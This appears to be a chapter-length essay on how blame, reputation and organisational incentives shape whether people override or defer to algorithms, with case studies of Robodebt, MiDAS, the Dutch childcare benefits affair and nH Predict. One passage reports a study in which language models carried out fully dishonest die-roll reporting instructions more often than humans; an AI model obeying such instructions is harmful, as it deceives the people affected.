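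The clerk would still glance at the notes too rarely. Properly checking an unusual claim saves $370 when everyone's losses are counted, so the glance is worth its $5 cost once about 1.4% of claims are unusual. At a desk where 5% are unusual, the clerk would skip the notes and save $2.50 per claim, while everyone together would lose $13.50 per claim.

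## Blame and reputation: how accountability moves the choice

A clerk who has read the covering note has done the checking but still has to choose between paying the claim and accepting the machine's refusal. The clerk may think less about the kitchen floor than about who will be angry if the choice is wrong.

### The blame threshold

Suppose a claim is either valid or invalid, so an override is a mistake whenever the machine's recommendation was right. The clerk believes that the machine is wrong with probability $q$. Let $B_{\text{override}}$ be the blame the clerk expects for an error after overriding, and $B_{\text{follow}}$ the blame for an error after following. Blame here includes a smaller bonus, a poor evaluation or a reprimand. Overriding carries an expected blame of $(1-q)B_{\text{override}}$, and following carries $qB_{\text{follow}}$. A clerk who only wants to avoid blame therefore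 overrides when

$$q > \frac{B_{\text{override}}}{B_{\text{override}}+B_{\text{follow}}}$$

If wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, the clerk overrides when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 50%. That threshold rises to 75% if a wrong override brings three times as much blame as wrongly following, and falls to 33% if wrongly following brings twice as much blame as a wrong override.

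In the earlier claims desk example, a clerk who checks an unusual claim and disagrees with the machine is right about 86% of the time. The clerk will override the machine unless they expect more than six times as much blame for wrongly overriding it as for wrongly following it. On ordinary claims, the clerk is right in only 24% of disagreements and should follow the machine. But the clerk will still override it if they expect more than about three times as much blame for wrongly following it as for wrongly overriding it.

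The same formula, with harm in place of blame, gives the threshold that is best for everyone. If a wrong refusal costs all parties together $1,000 and a wrong payment costs them $500, the clerk should pay once the chance that the refusal is wrong exceeds 500/1,500, or 33%. Blame does no damage if it is proportional to the harm. It often won't be, because managers can blame a clerk only for errors they discover. If wrong payments are five times as likely to be discovered as wrong refusals, as in the earlier audit example, a clerk who gets the same reprimand for every discovered error will overturn a refusal only when at least 83% sure it is wrong.

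Some managers resent an override even when it proves correct. Others think less of an employee who keeps following the machine, even when the machine is right. If $D$ is the cost to the clerk of departing from the recommendation, whatever the result, and $R$ is the cost of relying on it, whatever the result, the clerk overrides when

$$q > \frac{B_{\text{override}} + D - R}{B_{\text{override}}+B_{\text{follow}}}$$

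Suppose people are blamed equally for an error whether they followed the machine or overrode it. To minimize expected blame, they would override it when they thought it was more than 50% likely to be wrong. Adding a penalty for overriding, half as large as the blame for an error and applied whatever the outcome, raises that threshold to 75%. A penalty of the same size for relying on the machine instead lowers it to 25%. Researchers have found both kinds of penalty, in different settings.

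### Managers who punish overrides

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam found a departure penalty in a laboratory experiment. The current version of their paper, listed on Kremer's Frankfurt School page as *Managerial Blame and Defensive Adherence* (2026), is under revision for a journal.

In one experiment, participants acting as decision-makers carried out a simple diagnostic task. They had an algorithm's recommendation and relevant knowledge of their own. Other participants acted as managers and paid them a bonus afterwards. According to a press release on ResponseSource, the managers could see all the recommendations in some versions of the experiment, and one or none in others. Managers paid smaller bonuses to decision-makers who had departed from the recommendation, even when doing so had led to a better result. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make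 Decisions* reports that the penalty was especially likely when the decision ended badly.

The abstract in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024) reports that managers blamed people for overrides even though they knew that overrides tended to serve their own interests. In response, the decision-makers made too little use of what they knew. The press release adds that decisions got worse but gives no figures, so an employer can't tell from it how far the threshold moved.

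The researchers' explanation is that managers press people to follow the algorithm but can still blame them if the result is bad. People then also use the algorithm to protect themselves from blame. This is *defensive compliance*, which means following a recommendation because it is easier to defend, even though one's own information supports a different choice.

A manager who cannot see an employee's reasons may be right to distrust an override. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a court administrator with no other information should expect a typical override to be a mistake. Kremer and his co-authors, by contrast, gave decision-makers useful private knowledge, which made their overrides worth having. The press release advises organisations to encourage employees to override the machine whenever they disagree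 with it. That advice suits people with such knowledge, but it would have made the bail decisions worse.

### Workers who rely less when someone can see it

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) found the opposite penalty in a field experiment. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "clock" or "oven". After choosing a category, each worker saw an AI's answer and could switch to it if it differed from their own. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

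The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back to do it again for $20. A human-resources specialist scored the workers to help decide who returned. Almog told everyone that the specialist would consider only how accurate each worker was likely to be on the same task with the same AI. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and these workers knew it.

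| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | 56% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who reached the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not statistically significantly more accurate. They also didn't become better at spotting bad advice. Almog undid 14% of the private group's switches at random, which reduced that group's average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose reliance was visible. People who worried about appearances were therefore about as selective in turning down good and bad advice as if they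 had rejected it at random.

Almog models the decision with a cut-off. A worker is confident in the original answer with probability $p$, and the AI is right with probability $\kappa$. If the evaluator subtracts $\lambda$ points of accuracy for each point of reliance, the worker who wants the highest score switches only when

$$p \le \kappa - \lambda$$

To test whether the workers' fears were realistic, Almog asked returning workers to score 20 profiles of their colleagues. A higher score made a colleague more likely to become their partner, and they would earn 25 cents for each correct answer that partner gave. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. A colleague with 80% accuracy who had switched to the AI's answer on half the images would therefore score slightly below one with 70% accuracy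 who had switched on a fifth of them.

If the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.36 and the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker will keep any answer that has more than a 49% chance of being right. Without the penalty, the worker would need to be more than 85% sure. The evaluators may have had some reason to prefer workers who switched less, since of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less was probably more accurate alone. But no worker in the experiment was more accurate alone than the AI.

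The workers' main fear seems to have been that following the AI made them look unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, Almog let them choose a sentence for their public feedback praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Of the workers who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of those whose reliance was private.

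Almog tried to reassure half of the workers in the visible group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they relied on the AI no more than the other half did. Some said that the specialist would now expect more of them, and that they tried to meet that expectation by using the AI less.

### Why the penalties point in opposite directions

In Kremer's study, managers punished people for overriding the machine, whereas workers in Almog's study feared punishment for following it. The settings differ in what the evaluator saw and wanted to know.

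A manager who pays a bonus for a decision judges that one decision. If an employee overrode the advice and the decision went wrong, the manager can point to the moment the employee ignored good advice. The employee's reasons are hard to show in defence because they rested on private knowledge. Almog's specialist, by contrast, saw only totals over 50 images and had to judge what kind of worker had produced them. Someone who nearly always adopts the AI's answer over a long series seems to add little to it.

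Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses a mathematical model to show how concern for reputation can lead even people who reason well to override good recommendations from an algorithm. In the model, highly skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while less skilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. Overriding is therefore a sign of skill, so less skilled workers override good recommendations to avoid revealing how little they know. This result depends on observers believing that capable people sometimes disagree with the algorithm. If observers assumed that good employees follow it, workers would have an incentive to follow it too.

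The value of human knowledge also differed between the experiments. Kremer's decision-makers often had information the algorithm lacked, so the penalty caused over-delegation. In Almog's experiment, the penalty caused under-delegation because workers would have done better to adopt the AI's answer every time. Concern about an evaluator's opinion made decisions worse in both experiments.

This account fits both results, but it is an inference, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and pay. A direct test would keep those the same and change only whether the evaluator judged one decision or a long record.

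A clerk may be penalized both for overriding the machine and for always agreeing with it. When a policyholder complains, the manager reviews that one claim and sees that the clerk overrode the machine. Before a promotion, the manager compares the clerks' records, and a clerk who has never disagreed with the machine looks easy to replace. The clerk might then follow the machine on claims that are likely to attract complaints and override it on small claims that nobody will reopen, largely regardless of whether the machine is right.

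### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can also change how much blame an error brings. Albright suggests that lenient recommendations swayed the bail judges in her study by giving them "reputational cover". If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its recommendation. In terms of the blame threshold, the recommendation lowers $B_{\text{follow}}$.

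This protection from blame may sometimes help. A judge who fears headlines about released defendants may detain too many people, and an algorithm's recommendation to release could move the judge closer to the decision that is best for everyone. But the judge is also protected from blame when the algorithm is wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess, whose work Almog cites, build a related model in which a recommendation changes what the decision-maker prefers by making it less attractive to go against it. For example, a doctor may fear the consequences of not testing a patient whom the machine has labelled high-risk. The decision-maker then responds too strongly to the recommendation, even after interpreting its information correctly. Showing the doctor better accuracy figures would not fix this, because the doctor has no false belief about the machine.

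They propose that the machine recommend the cautious option less readily and give no recommendation when it is least certain. Suppose a judge will overturn a recommendation to detain only when at least 75% sure that it is wrong. If the machine recommends detention for every doubtful defendant, the judge will detain many whom they would otherwise have released. If it gives no recommendation in doubtful cases, the judge can decide on the facts without having to overturn one.

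When doctors worry about liability, they are partly worrying about how a jury would judge them. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient suffered harm. Participants judged a doctor who accepted advice to provide standard care less harshly than one who rejected it, but rejecting advice to provide non-standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

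A doctor who wants to avoid liability therefore has a strong reason to follow an AI that recommends the usual treatment. An unusual patient is most at risk in this situation. The doctor may know of a fact that makes the usual treatment dangerous, but acting on it would mean going against both the AI and common practice. If the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor's legal risk depends less on whether the doctor follows it, and the threshold is closer to 50%.

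In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them the AI's error rates made them less likely to do so. Radiologists who expect such verdicts have good reason to act on weak alarms, since an unnecessary follow-up scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed diagnosis.

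Both liability studies used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and learn much more about the patient. The studies are therefore better evidence about which choice looks worse to the public than about how often doctors would lose in court.

### Who gets the blame

As *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) explains, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

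The claims clerk is in this position if the insurer allows two minutes a file and then disciplines the clerk for signing a bad refusal. The clerk's formal authority to pay the claim makes the accusation plausible. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* also describes people shifting blame onto the machine. A hiring manager who knows that a screening tool is biased may use it anyway and attribute the discriminatory result to "the system". This manager doesn't have automation bias, since they already distrust the tool, so a better interface would make no difference.

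People do not always blame the operator. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and they judged humans and machines similarly. Blaming one also reduced how much they blamed the other. Elish's argument, by contrast, draws on real accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After an accident, the public may not know who broke a rule, and the organisation that bought the machine has an interest in what the public learns.

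Organisations can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility by how they describe the machine. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then gave 813 of them 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, and some that the author was Alex, a human employee.

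Across the whole sample, the description made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. It did matter to managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for finding errors without false alarms (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
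| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

Calling the author a human employee did not have the same effects, so the managers weren't simply treating ALEX-3 like a junior colleague. One manager interviewed for the study said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But an organisation can't discipline the technology, so the responsibility the manager gives up does not pass to anyone who can be held accountable.

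The extra requests for review may have been sensible, since managers who had checked badly may have known it. The researchers paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for requesting one otherwise. In a workplace, though, a request creates work for a second reviewer, who may have the same attitude to ALEX-3.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, generalises too far in presenting the study as evidence that the practice makes workers "sloppier and lazier". The effect appears in a minority of the sample, about 190 managers if the survey's 23% still held, and they were split among the three descriptions. The researchers found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. Still, organisations chose whether to put AI on their charts, and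 those that did may differ from the rest in ways nobody measured.

*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in a Wharton business school study disagreed about who should answer for an AI's mistakes and said the responsibility was unclear. If the clerk, the manager and the software team each expect someone else to take the blame, $B_{\text{follow}}$ is low for all of them.

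### Getting the machine to do what one would rather not

A person can also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, participants could earn more by overstating the number they rolled on a die. When they reported the rolls themselves, only about 5% cheated.

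Other participants had a machine report for them. Some wrote explicit rules for it, some chose the data from which it would learn, and some set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. More than 84% of those who set a goal cheated at least partly. Cheating under the other two methods fell in between. Participants who set a goal of profit could get much the same result as with the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6", but without having to spell out the lie.

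Delegating to the machine lets the participants keep a better opinion of themselves. Unlike delegation driven by fear of a manager, this can happen even when nobody would blame them. It also differs from missing the context of a case, because the participants knew that the number on the die was the fact that mattered and delegated in a way that let them ignore it.

The researchers also let people give instructions in ordinary language to human agents and to language models. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans. But the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, which many human agents refused even when refusing cost them money. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones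 may refuse more or less often.

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although doing so made the experiment take much longer. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. Selfish people may be more likely to delegate, which could explain part of that gap. The researchers included a version with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT to isolate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility.

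People in offices often give machines goals. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* observes that a manager who tells an agent to fill vacancies faster has specified a result and left every judgement about how to reach it to the system. An insurance manager who tells a system to "reduce overpayment" has done the same. The manager may sincerely want fewer mistaken payments, but if the system meets the goal by refusing valid claims that are hard to document, the manager never had to decide that those policyholders should go unpaid.

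### Judging the result or judging the reasoning

An organisation can hold people accountable for the result of a decision or for how they reached it. Under *outcome accountability*, the clerk answers for whether the decision on the claim turned out to be correct, and under *process accountability*, for whether the reasoning was sound given what was in the file.

Outcome accountability can penalize good decisions that turn out badly. Suppose that in a year two clerks check the same 50 unusual claims, all refused by the machine, and both disagree with every refusal. If their judgment is right 86% of the time, the clerk who overrides every refusal makes about seven wrong payments, and the clerk who signs them all makes about 43 wrong refusals. If auditors examine every payment but only one wrong refusal in ten comes to light, the record will show seven errors for the clerk who overrode and about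 four for the clerk who signed. A manager who judges by the record will prefer the clerk who signed, despite about six times as many errors, while a reviewer who read the covering notes in the 50 files would prefer the clerk who overrode.

The best-known experiment on accountability and automation is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions, and they could check it against other instruments on the screen. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They were less likely to miss events the aid had missed or to follow its wrong directions.

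That study supports some kinds of accountability, though it is sometimes read as support for accountability in general. Students held accountable for their response time or for how well they kept the aircraft on track showed no similar improvement. A clerk who answers mainly for the number of files closed is in much the same position. The experiment also gave the students a reliable way to find out when the aid was wrong, so it was enough that accountability made them check. It did not compare judging people on outcomes with judging them on their reasoning.

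Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) finds that pressure to justify a decision makes people think harder mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also want accuracy, care about the reasoning, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

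These conditions help explain why accountability backfired in Kremer's and Almog's studies. In both, people did what they thought the evaluator wanted. Kremer's decision-makers could infer that managers wanted them to follow the algorithm. Almog told workers that the specialist cared only about accuracy, but they still believed the specialist would prefer people who trusted their own judgement.

Process accountability, in which people answer for their methods rather than their results, is not always better, either. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time, but those who answered for their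 methods shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and shared more useful knowledge than those who answered only for their results.

The forecasters eventually learned the answer to every question, so good results were a fair measure of good judgement, and a bad method showed in the results before long. For an insurer's clerks, judging by results makes more sense for repair estimates than for refused claims. The builder's invoice arrives within weeks and shows how accurate the estimate was, but many policyholders with valid claims give up without appealing, so the insurer may never learn that it was wrong to refuse them.

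The pressure also depends on the type of decision. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla distinguish everyday operating decisions from reporting decisions, which other people will review. They argue that reporting decisions carry more accountability, and that research should test whether people rely on algorithms differently for the two. A finance employee might freely use a forecast to order stock but hesitate to put it in published accounts. Alternatively, the employee might cite the algorithm in the accounts because it is easier to defend than a personal estimate.

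A process review can also produce defensive compliance if the approved process is to follow the machine. Suppose the insurer's reviewers check only whether a clerk filled in the justification form for each override. Every override then creates a document they can fault, while a clerk who signs all the machine's refusals never has to fill in the form and keeps a spotless record. If the reviewers instead ask what the clerk made of the covering note, whichever way the clerk decided, a clerk who signed without reading it can't answer.

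## What organisations gain from delegating, and cases where people were harmed

Organisations have their own reasons to let machines decide. A clerk who signs refusals without reading them may be trying to meet a manager's quota, and the manager may be trying to meet the owner's savings target. In several well-documented cases, governments used automated systems to accuse tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and the systems could not take into account facts that would have cleared many of the accused.

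### Savings now, errors later and elsewhere

When an insurer replaces clerks with a machine, it saves on salaries that same year. The losses from the machine's errors come later, if at all, and fall mostly on other people. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses claims of $2,000 each, and one claimant in ten contests the refusal and wins. On average, the insurer pays out $200 per refused claim and keeps $1,800. Wrong refusals would remain profitable unless courts made the insurer pay at least $20,000 to each claimant who won.

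Few people challenge refusals. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about one refusal in ten, and nobody knows how many of the others were wrong.

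A public agency has no shareholders, but a minister can get a proposal into the budget if it is forecast to save money. The minister gets the credit when the government announces the saving, and someone else may be running the department by the time a court orders refunds.

Volume targets add to the pressure, because careful reading is the easiest part of a case to cut. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that a system at Cigna, another American insurer, let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. No doctor can read a patient's file in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors signed the machine's decisions without checking them.

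An organisation can also pass its incentives to a vendor. A vendor paid a share of the savings earns more when a claim is denied, while one paid a fixed fee per file earns the same either way. The buyer may like paying a share of the savings because it pays nothing unless the system saves money, but money withheld from people with valid claims also counts as savings unless someone discovers the error.

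Competition can put a careful insurer at a disadvantage. In the earlier claims-desk example, when 20% of claims were unusual, delegating the whole desk saved the insurer about $20 per claim and cost claimants about $38. An insurer that delegates can use that saving to lower premiums. Customers can compare premiums in minutes, but they can't easily compare how carefully two insurers read covering notes. The insurer that keeps its clerks may therefore lose customers who would have been better off staying. When customers can quickly see the quality of a decision, as when a shop runs out of bread, competition discourages bad delegation instead.

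### Orders to use AI

Some employers now tell staff to use AI, and check whether they do. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, published a memo saying the company would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, and that teams wanting more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. In June Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers to consider AI use when evaluating employees. In August Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for missing a deadline to start using AI coding tools. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking senior employees' log-ins to its AI tools and would consider them when deciding promotions.

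Other employees were ranked by how much AI they used. Usage is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes, and vendors usually charge by the token. The Information reported in April 2026 that a leaderboard on Meta's internal network ranked employees by the tokens they used, and that some left AI agents running for hours to raise their rank. The leaderboard was taken down within days. In May the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were giving an AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage figures, although the company had told them the figures would not count in performance evaluations.

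Tokens measure what a company spends on AI, so a ranking by tokens rewards waste. A target for AI use can also change which decisions people delegate. The claims clerk in the earlier example signed everything unread until 43% of claims were unusual. If the clerk also received $10 for each file left to the machine, that threshold would rise to

$$\frac{38+10}{88} \approx 55\%$$

and with a reward of $50 the clerk would sign everything, even if every claim were unusual.

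The Meta and Amazon reports are evidence of wasted computing, not of wrongful decisions about customers. Many of the employees under these policies write software, and tests or colleagues can catch some of their mistakes. A similar target at a claims desk would be riskier because the person best placed to notice a mistake is the claimant, who cannot see the machine's reasoning.

Employers may also have a good reason to push staff to use a tool. The hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study lost money by leaving old prices in place, and staff who have never tried a useful tool can't judge when to rely on it. Employers can address this lack of experience by requiring staff to learn the tool, without rewarding them for using it on every file.

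### A year's income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used a fixed rule simple enough to apply by hand. People on these benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only annual figures, so the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

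For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 total evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The student then appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, so the scheme calculates a debt.

The annual figure did not show when the student had earned the money, which was the decisive fact. The student's own reports did, but the scheme treated the average as better evidence unless the student could prove otherwise. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed.

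Before Robodebt, officials looked into such mismatches themselves and could obtain payroll records from employers. The scheme largely removed that step and left people to find old payslips, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It sent about as many notices in a week as officials had previously handled in a year.

The government expected to gain from the recovered money. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traces the scheme to a Department of Human Services proposal that the social services minister put forward as a budget measure in 2015. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes describes a rushed launch and public servants who went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings." She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Some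 officials therefore knew what was wrong with the rule, and a better machine would not have changed their incentives.

### Fraud findings without an investigator

According to the University of Michigan (2024), Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession in which the state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3%. In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases by fixed rules. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency also ran the system on six years of old claims.

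MiDAS could detect that a claimant and an employer had reported different earnings, but it could not determine why. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but a mismatch can also come from a misread question or an employer's mistake. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, alleged that it sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. They also alleged that it spread people's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread earnings over a year.

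Michigan gained from repayments and the penalties added to them. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had automatically added large fines.

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of fraud findings made without human involvement. When the agency finished a wider review in 2017, it reported that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong. Of roughly 22,600 further findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped, but a 44% error rate means their involvement was a weak safeguard.

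### A risk score without a reason

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a machine-learning model as well as strict rules. Parents received an allowance towards the cost of childcare and had to pay part of the bill themselves. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in documents incorrectly or paid too little of their share. It stopped their allowances without giving reasons and demanded back what they had already received.

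The model helped to choose whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy and adjusted itself with experience. Journalists found that it gave higher risk scores to people with low incomes, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that it also flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

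Parents can fill in a form inaccurately without being dishonest. Someone on irregular shifts, for example, may estimate next year's income badly and fully intend to correct it. The tax authority had set the model to predict inaccuracy regardless of intent, so even a perfect model would have sent such parents to the investigators. The strict recovery rules then turned a small mistake into a debt that could run to tens of thousands of euros.

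The authority required an official to review each flagged case by hand, but weakened this check by not telling the official why the model had given the parent a high score. An official who knew that a low income had raised the score could have disregarded it. Without that information, officials had a reason to suspect the parent but no way to test the suspicion.

The government wanted its anti-fraud work to pay for itself through recovered money, so officials had reason to find debts. A later parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how the affair happened. According to the summary of the evidence in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), officials had come to see social security more as something to protect from abuse than as a way to help people. Digitisation and budget cuts had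 meanwhile left people with less help in completing forms, which made innocent mistakes more likely at a time when the state was punishing them more severely.

The model was only one cause of the affair. It directed the recovery rules at poorer families, but people wrote and applied those rules, and officials also investigated entire groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency.

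### How long correction took

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Fixed rule | Fixed rules | Learned model chose cases; officials applied strict rules |
| In use | 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | Model: April 2013 to July 2020 |
| People harmed | 381,000 wrongly made to pay | About 34,000 wrong findings by the computer alone | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 |
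| Compensation | A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020; a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | $20 million, with final approval in January 2024 | Still under way in 2025 |

The New Daily (2023) puts the money wrongly recovered in Australia at more than A$750 million. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued it for almost three more years. During that time a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept applying the rule to everyone else, in effect treating an error in the rule as a series of errors in particular cases.

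Michigan stopped the automated findings sooner but took longer to pay. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state opposed compensation until its Supreme Court ruled for them in 2022. The attorney general called the resulting settlement "fair compensation" (State of Michigan, 2022). It covered only people from whom the state had seized money on or after 9 March 2015, about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 accused through the automated system, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That averages about $2,500 each before lawyers' fees.

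The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee reported that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". Political consequences this large are rare, and even these came more than eight years after the harsh treatment began.

Two of the three systems used rules simple enough to explain in a sentence, but their errors still weren't corrected quickly. The simplicity did help once a court examined the rules, because a lawyer could show with one example that income averaging was wrong in principle. A parent given a high score by a learned model couldn't do the same, because neither the parent nor the reviewing official could see what had produced the score.

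### nH Predict: what patients allege and what courts have found

Private insurers have similar reasons to automate refusals, but far less of the evidence is public. The best-known dispute is over nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. According to Potter, the program compares a recovering patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. A patient who heals more slowly than similar patients did is an unusual case.

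The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. The lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that the company let the program override doctors' judgement and knew few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies this. It describes the program as a guide for planning care and says doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

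The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often present this as an established 90% error rate. If both numbers are right, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 refusals and won 18. The other 9,980 were never tested on appeal, so the overall error rate is unknown. It could be far below 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, because very ill people may give up on a good case.

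Reporters have also obtained internal documents, which are better evidence than the complaint but are not a court's findings. The news site STAT reported that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to averages, an employee could still extend one patient's stay, but would have to shorten others to compensate. A target like that can lead staff to treat the projection as a decision, even if the company calls it a guide.

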